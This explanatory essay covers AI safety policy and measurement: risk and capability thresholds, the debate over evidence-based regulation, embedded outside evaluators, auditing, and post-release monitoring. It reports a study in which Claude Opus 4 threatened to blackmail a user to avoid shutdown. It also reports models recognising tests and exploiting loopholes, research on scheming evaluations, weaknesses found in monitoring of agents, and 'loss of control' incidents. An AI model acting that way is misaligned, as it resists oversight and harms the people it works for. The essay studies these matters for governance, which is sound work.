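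Even a perfectly accurate index could not show whether Anthropic had reached its threshold or how close it was, because the index measures the share of work that AI leads, while the threshold is a doubling of the speed of progress. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, the whole job would take 74% of the time, a speed-up of about 1.35 times. The true figure could be lower, because Claude's work takes time and people have to supervise it, or higher, because AI can also help with the work that people lead.

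### From a risk limit to a capability limit

Koessler and colleagues think companies should start from the harm they are willing to accept. A company would first set a risk threshold, then model the paths from a capability to harm, and work out the capability level at which the risk would exceed the threshold. Its daily decisions would rely mainly on the resulting capability threshold, which is easier to test.

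The hypothetical cyberattack from the discussion of risk models shows how this could work. With 200 attempts a year, $2 million of damage from each success and four independent steps that each succeed with probability *p*, the expected annual damage is 400*p*⁴ million dollars. This stays within a limit of $50 million only if *p* is at most about 0.595. An AI model that raised the chance of success at each step from 50% to 60% would therefore need extra safeguards. The company would still have to find out what test score corresponds to that much help.

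This method requires a company to consider how likely a harm is. Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly considered whether a capability could cause a disaster, which can make thresholds too strict if criminals can't get access to the model or society has good defences. A company could also express the risks from hacking and biology in the same unit, such as expected deaths, and see whether it was tolerating far more of one than of the other. Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder for the company to decide that whatever risk a finished model poses is acceptable.

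However, the company would then be tempted to lower the estimate. In the example, a 60% success rate at each step gives an expected damage of $52 million, just over the $50 million limit, while 59% gives $48 million, just under it. No expert could honestly claim to tell those two rates apart. The result also depends on the risk model. If the steps were perfectly correlated, the expected damage would be $200 million even without help from AI, so no capability threshold could bring it under the limit.

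For these reasons, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform capability thresholds but not determine them. This is sensible while the estimates are uncertain, but it weakens the protection against excuses. A company that treats its risk limit as one consideration among several can find another that outweighs it.

### Who decides what to count

Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to decide how much risk is acceptable. Abigail Jacobs and Deirdre Mulligan argue in *The Hidden Governance in AI* (The Regulatory Review) that people make policy earlier, when they define a concept and choose how to measure it. They are writing about government agencies that buy AI systems, but the argument also applies to thresholds.

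One example is EVAAS, a commercial tool that American schools have used to measure teacher quality. It reduces many ideas of good teaching to changes in pupils' test scores. One teacher's score rose from 6 to 96 out of 100 within a year, and schools in poor districts tend to get lower scores for reasons that may have little to do with their teachers. If a school dismisses teachers with low scores, the people who designed the measure have helped decide who loses a job, although nobody elected them and few parents know what choices they made.

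AI thresholds involve similar choices. A law that defines catastrophe by deaths and property damage leaves discrimination and lost privacy out of that definition. A compute threshold directs attention to large general-purpose models and away from smaller specialised ones, such as a model trained only on biological data. An apparently technical update can also change who has to follow the rules. The forecast for the end of 2028 implies that if the Commission raised its threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶, about half of the 165 models would no longer automatically come under the duties for systemic risk.

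Jacobs and Mulligan want agencies to state their assumptions and open such decisions to outside experts and the public, especially when an agency turns a vague word like "appropriate" into a fixed number. They suggest public comment periods and staged reviews, among other methods. These would suit a decision about how many deaths make a catastrophe, which needn't change every year, but would be too slow for choosing test questions that may leak or become too easy within months. A government could consult the public on which harms to count and how much risk to accept, and let experts update the tests within those limits.

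The experts' choices would still affect policy, because more models would score below the same threshold on a harder test. Jacobs and Mulligan's argument also applies to rules without numbers. If a legislature leaves "material" undefined, a company's safety team, and perhaps later a judge, will decide what it means.

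## Whether policy should wait for measurement

Some people think legislators shouldn't write rules like these until researchers can measure the danger. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the California bill with the $100 million threshold, he said regulation "must be based on empirical evidence and science". Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz wants governments to keep to existing law until they understand how much risk AI adds beyond that of ordinary computer systems. Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell quote both men in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* and argue against them.

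The demand that policy wait for measurement has three premises: regulation should rest on evidence, good evidence is measured evidence, and governments should measure first and act later where measurements are missing. Almost everyone accepts the first. People disagree about how much evidence a rule needs, what kind, and what governments should do until they have it.

### How much evidence a rule needs

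*A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), by Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers, calls for a high standard of evidence when governments adopt "highly committal policy". This is a much weaker demand than proof before any rule. A ban on publishing model weights would be highly committal, but a requirement to tell the government that a model exists would not.

Casper and colleagues similarly distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with AI systems, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a compulsory nutrition label is a process rule. They accept that poor scientific understanding can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules would require companies to keep records that are part of the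 missing evidence.

The two groups therefore agree more than their titles suggest, but Casper's group is more suspicious of people who ask for delay. It points out that five of the article's 17 authors, including a vice-president at Meta and several company founders, had business affiliations that the article left out. The authors later added a note that some of them had unlisted affiliations, without saying which. Casper's group also prints three unlabelled quotations and invites readers to guess their origin. One is from a doctor's testimony to Congress about tobacco in 1965, one from a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and one from a 2024 letter by members of Congress about AI regulation.

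The three are uncomfortably alike, but this doesn't show the letter was wrong. People ask for more evidence when they want to stall and when the evidence is weak, and one has to look at the evidence to tell which.

### Evidence that isn't a measurement

Fields differ in what they accept as evidence. Medical regulators usually want randomised trials, economic policymakers also use theory and forecasts, and a criminal court can convict on a witness's word. A government that accepted only measurements would have to ignore much other evidence, including incidents. The break-in at Hugging Face, for example, was clearly serious even without a score. Anthropic and OpenAI expanded their work with outside evaluators in 2026 after a series of incidents, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

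Measured evidence also favours problems that are easy to measure. Developers can easily check whether a model makes openly hostile statements about a group, and can train it not to. Casper and colleagues note that models trained this way still show subtler biases in the words and ideas they connect with different groups. A government that relied on the check for hostile statements might think the problem was solved.

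A good safety record can be misleading too. The space shuttle Challenger had completed nine missions before it broke apart in 1986, and Casper's group says that people neglected safety warnings partly because of this record. Nine successes prove little about the risk of a rare disaster. Even if every launch had a 28% chance of ending in disaster, nine in a row would succeed 5% of the time. Engineers had warned that the rubber seals in the boosters might fail in cold weather, which was a good reason to worry regardless of the record.

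Officials often want figures anyway, and the historian Theodore Porter argues in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that this demand comes largely from distrust. He calls quantification "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide". One of his main examples is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which had to defend its dams and levees in Congress against railways, power companies and rival agencies, and so developed increasingly elaborate rules for comparing costs and benefits. French state engineers could calculate just as well, but they belonged to a respected elite and could rely more on their own discretion.

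An AI regulator would be in much the same position as the Corps. If it blocked a model because its staff were worried, the company would call the decision arbitrary, but if the model had exceeded a published limit, the staff could say they had only applied the rule. Porter explains why people trust figures, but that trust doesn't make the figures accurate. An agency that few people trust may choose a poor measure over a good judgement because the measure is easier to defend.

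### Measuring first when companies hold the data

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly, while evidence about its risks arrives slowly. Governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report deliberately makes no policy recommendations.

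Much depends on whether the government can undo its decision. Suppose some kind of AI misuse either does $100 million of damage a year or does none. A rule that costs $30 million a year would prevent all the damage, and a one-year study would show whether the damage is real. These are the expected net benefits over ten years:

| Choice | 50% chance that the damage is real | 10% chance that the damage is real |
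|---|---|---|
| Adopt the rule permanently | $200 million | −$200 million |
| Study for a year, then decide | $315 million | $63 million |
| Adopt the rule now, then keep or repeal it after the study | $335 million | $43 million |

If the chance is 50%, a temporary rule is slightly better than waiting, and waiting is much better than a rule nobody can repeal. If the chance is 10%, waiting is best. But this assumes the study will take place and give an answer. If companies hold the data and will share it only when a rule requires them to, a government that waits learns nothing. The temporary rule is then the best choice even at 10%, as long as it makes the study possible.

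Casper and colleagues think AI policy is often in that situation. In February 2023 Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Companies also have a legal reason not to write dangers down, because people who sue them can use the documents in court. Casper's group quotes a business guide on the trouble an engineer can cause by emailing a supervisor about a design flaw. Some of the evidence may therefore never exist unless the law requires companies to create it.

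The group lists 15 things governments could do to produce evidence. They include protecting whistleblowers and requiring companies to register models, commission independent risk assessments, monitor models after release and report incidents. The group compared seven jurisdictions in February 2025 and found that none fully required independent risk assessments. By its count, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 measures and the United States only one, a government AI institute. California and New York have since passed laws that fill some of the gaps.

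Companies might object that these duties are a burden and could lead to stricter rules later. Casper's group replies that several large developers have already promised to carry out the most demanding ones, and that stricter rules would follow only if the new information persuaded policymakers. This is a good answer to the worry about later rules but a less convincing one about the burden, because a small company may not have made such promises. Paperwork can also be nearly useless as evidence, as the vague wording of many company safety frameworks shows.

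Supporters of evidence-based policy now want governments to speed up the production of evidence as well as use it. They propose, for example, that governments encourage testing before release, require large companies to disclose more about their safety practices, and protect outside researchers from legal threats. They also suggest agreeing in advance on what a government will do if particular evidence appears, so that people who disagree about the risk can still agree on a plan. One remaining difference is that Casper's group would let governments require independent assessments, while the others propose incentives.

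It is reasonable to want better measurement whether or not policy waits for it. Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *How can we best evaluate agentic AI*, call a research plan for measuring AI agents critical to evidence-based governance. But a rule can also lead people to develop the measure. Siddhi Pal, who studies the AI workforce, argues in Diplomatic Courier that governments lack information more than they lack rules, yet in one of her own examples the rule came first. From February 2025 the EU required organisations that use AI to train their staff in "AI literacy", although nobody had agreed on what that meant. The European Commission, the OECD and the non-profit Code.org then worked out a definition.

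### Three policies from one critique

Doubts about AI measurements don't lead to any one policy. In July 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute criticised tests for "scheming", in which researchers look for signs that a model is secretly working against people's wishes. It found that many relied on anecdotes, had no control conditions and led people to exaggerated conclusions. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, President Trump's AI adviser David Sacks took this as confirmation that the tests were "effectively designed to grab headlines". Séb Krier of Google DeepMind said that most papers on scheming offered interpretations of cherry-picked results.

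In one famous example from Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal a fictional user's affair to stop him from shutting it down. The researchers had set out to produce blackmail and kept removing the model's other options until it happened. Aengus Lynch, who led the study, defends it as a way to show people what the risks look like. The study shows that the model could resort to blackmail, but not how often it would in ordinary use. If many measurements exaggerate danger in this way, they are a poor reason to restrict AI.

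If measurements miss danger, that is a reason for precaution. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. In 2025, several companies released new models with additional safeguards because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Casper's group also worries more about the dangers that current evidence leaves out.

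Narayanan and Kapoor, who consider estimates of extinction risk merely unreliable, prefer policies that would do some good whether the risk is high or low. All three responses are compatible with the complaint that a test has poor validity. To get from that complaint to a policy, people need a further premise, such as a reason to think the errors run in one direction or a view about who should bear the burden of proof. Manheim's *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid* warns against both trusting evaluations and ignoring them. It points out that people who ignored them have repeatedly been wrong about what AI couldn't do, while some others expected superhuman AI by now.

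### What outside evaluators may see and publish

Since September 2026, much of the demand for evidence has been for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside an AI company with roughly an employee's access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. It also argues that some of the worst risks come from models that a company uses internally before release. How well the company monitors those models also matters, and outsiders can't learn that from testing the models alone.

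Anthropic promised employee-level access in September, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match it. In October Anthropic gave it to METR, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms for METR at Anthropic differ from those for Apollo at OpenAI, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) describe:

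| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | About the same as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Selected models, training data and records, and staff whom OpenAI chooses |
| Publication | Anthropic can't veto findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

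Under a further restriction, if an engineer told Apollo that colleagues had ignored an alarm, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo verified it independently. Apollo could still tell readers that OpenAI had declined to confirm something. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements because OpenAI made them voluntarily, but thinks they fall well short of Altman's promise. Mother Jones agrees that the access is too limited. It discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but readers can check most of the terms in the companies' announcements.

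Anthropic doesn't treat all its evaluators like METR. SecureBio, a non-profit that is reviewing the chemical and biological part of Anthropic's latest risk report, needs approval to publish. Another evaluator is the consulting firm Accenture. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* quotes Anthropic saying that Accenture helps businesses and governments deploy AI. That work gives Accenture useful experience and a commercial interest in people trusting AI.

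*In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (Brookings, 2026) argues that good access doesn't guarantee good evidence. After the Hugging Face break-in, two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit spent six days at OpenAI. They had so much to review that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's. More time would have helped, but evaluators also need methods. Anka Reuel told NPR that results become less reliable as researchers move from testing a model to testing whole systems and groups of agents.

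Evaluators also need some idea of what they have missed. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring of its agents. They found several new ones, but this doesn't show how many remain. Two teams working separately could make a rough estimate. Suppose one finds ten weaknesses, the other finds eight, and four are on both lists. The second team found 40% of the weaknesses the first team found, so its eight are probably about 40% of the total, which would be 20. Together the teams have found 14, leaving about six. If some weaknesses are easier for everyone to find, the true total is probably higher.

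The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out, doesn't explain what that means in practice. They propose a common way to describe types and levels of access, which would at least let readers see how much an evaluator could have found.

### Who audits the auditors

AI companies choose their own evaluators, and an evaluator who writes a harsh report may not be invited back. The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, has published minimum conditions for independence. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that these conditions have serious gaps. For example, the check on an evaluator's employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. In his invented example, a man evaluates a company he founded with his sister, who offers him a job at four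 times his salary during the evaluation.

Better disclosure would reveal the job offer, but evaluators would still worry about future access. They would worry less if a regulator chose and paid them. Letting evaluators publish without approval also helps, because readers can then see whether their reports are ever critical.

The US government has so far left these matters to the companies. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of control. Each company monitors its models, has an internal team check that the monitoring works, hires an outside auditor or evaluator to check it again, and appoints an independent board committee to oversee everything and make sure problems are fixed.

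The accord is voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of it as "police yourselves". The accord doesn't set up a common auditor or specify a testing method, so two companies could keep their promises with very different audits. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

Illinois has an AI audit law, SB 315, and California's AB 1405 provides for a register of AI auditors. A register can help people identify auditors and complain about bad ones. But AI auditors don't yet have anything comparable to the detailed accounting standards that financial auditors use to check a company's books. Without such standards, a compulsory audit may show only that a company followed its own procedures.

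An accurate warning may also achieve nothing. Torchbearer Community's *Evaluating AI capabilities* reports Gabriel Alfour's objection that warnings matter only if somebody has to act on them, and that no meaningful regulation would yet stop a model because of an evaluation. This is a reason to decide the consequences of a bad result before the evaluation starts.

### Watching models after release

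Evaluators inside a company can learn a lot about a model before release, but less about what happens once millions of people use it. In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops on monitoring AI systems after release. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) report in *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* that people who do this work repeatedly asked for guidance on methods. Gasser and colleagues cite this March 2026 report on how far post-release monitoring lags behind pre-release testing.

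This imbalance also weakens pre-release tests. If a test suggests that a customer-service agent will give out private information once in 10,000 conversations, only records of real conversations can show whether the prediction was right.

Governments may not need new laws to demand such records for the systems they use themselves. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue that existing laws on procurement, performance measurement and evidence-based policymaking already give authorities a mandate for ongoing evaluation. For example, an agency buying an AI system could require monitoring in the contract.

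### Alternatives to a score

Incident reporting lets governments learn from harm that has already happened, including harm that no test was designed to find. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A count like this is hard to interpret without knowing how much companies use their agents and how many incidents they miss. If one company detects 80% of its 100 incidents, it will report 80. If another detects 20% of its 200 incidents, it will report 40 and look twice as safe. To compare companies, regulators need a common definition of an incident, figures on use, and an estimate of each company's detection rate. Testers could estimate that rate by staging incidents and counting how many the company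 notices.

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. Britain has required safety cases from offshore oil platforms since the 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. Apollo's work at OpenAI has a similar structure. Apollo will assess four claims: that training gave models no incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did.

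From such an argument, a regulator can see which evidence supports each claim and whether the argument would still hold if one claim were false. For example, even if models had an incentive to misbehave, good detection might still prevent serious harm. But most of the claims need measurements. To show that models' reasoning would reveal their misbehaviour, someone has to measure how often monitors catch deliberate misbehaviour, and a model that recognises the test could distort the result.

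Process duties need less measurement, since an official can check that a company assessed a risk without knowing how large the risk is. They can also help governments keep up with changing systems. Gasser and colleagues report that US guidance on AI medical devices requires a plan for how a system will change after approval and how the company will check each change. Governments still need some measure to decide which companies the duties apply to, and evidence about results to tell whether the process makes anyone safer.

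Liability makes a company pay for harm it has caused, so nobody has to predict the harm in advance. It would work better if companies also had to keep safety records. Casper and colleagues want courts to be able to compare a company's records with its competitors', which would reward companies for careful work rather than for keeping no records. But liability can't do much about a disaster that costs more than the company owns.

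Courts would also have to decide whether AI caused the harm, which can depend on uplift. Suppose a kind of fraud succeeds in 10% of attempts without AI and 15% with it. Of every 15 successful frauds that used AI, about five succeeded because of it and ten would have succeeded anyway. If nobody can tell which are which, the chance that AI caused any one of them to succeed is a third. Every victim who had to prove that AI probably caused their loss would therefore lose the case, even though AI caused a third of the losses. A court could instead make the developer pay a third of each victim's loss, but it would need a good estimate of uplift to set that share.
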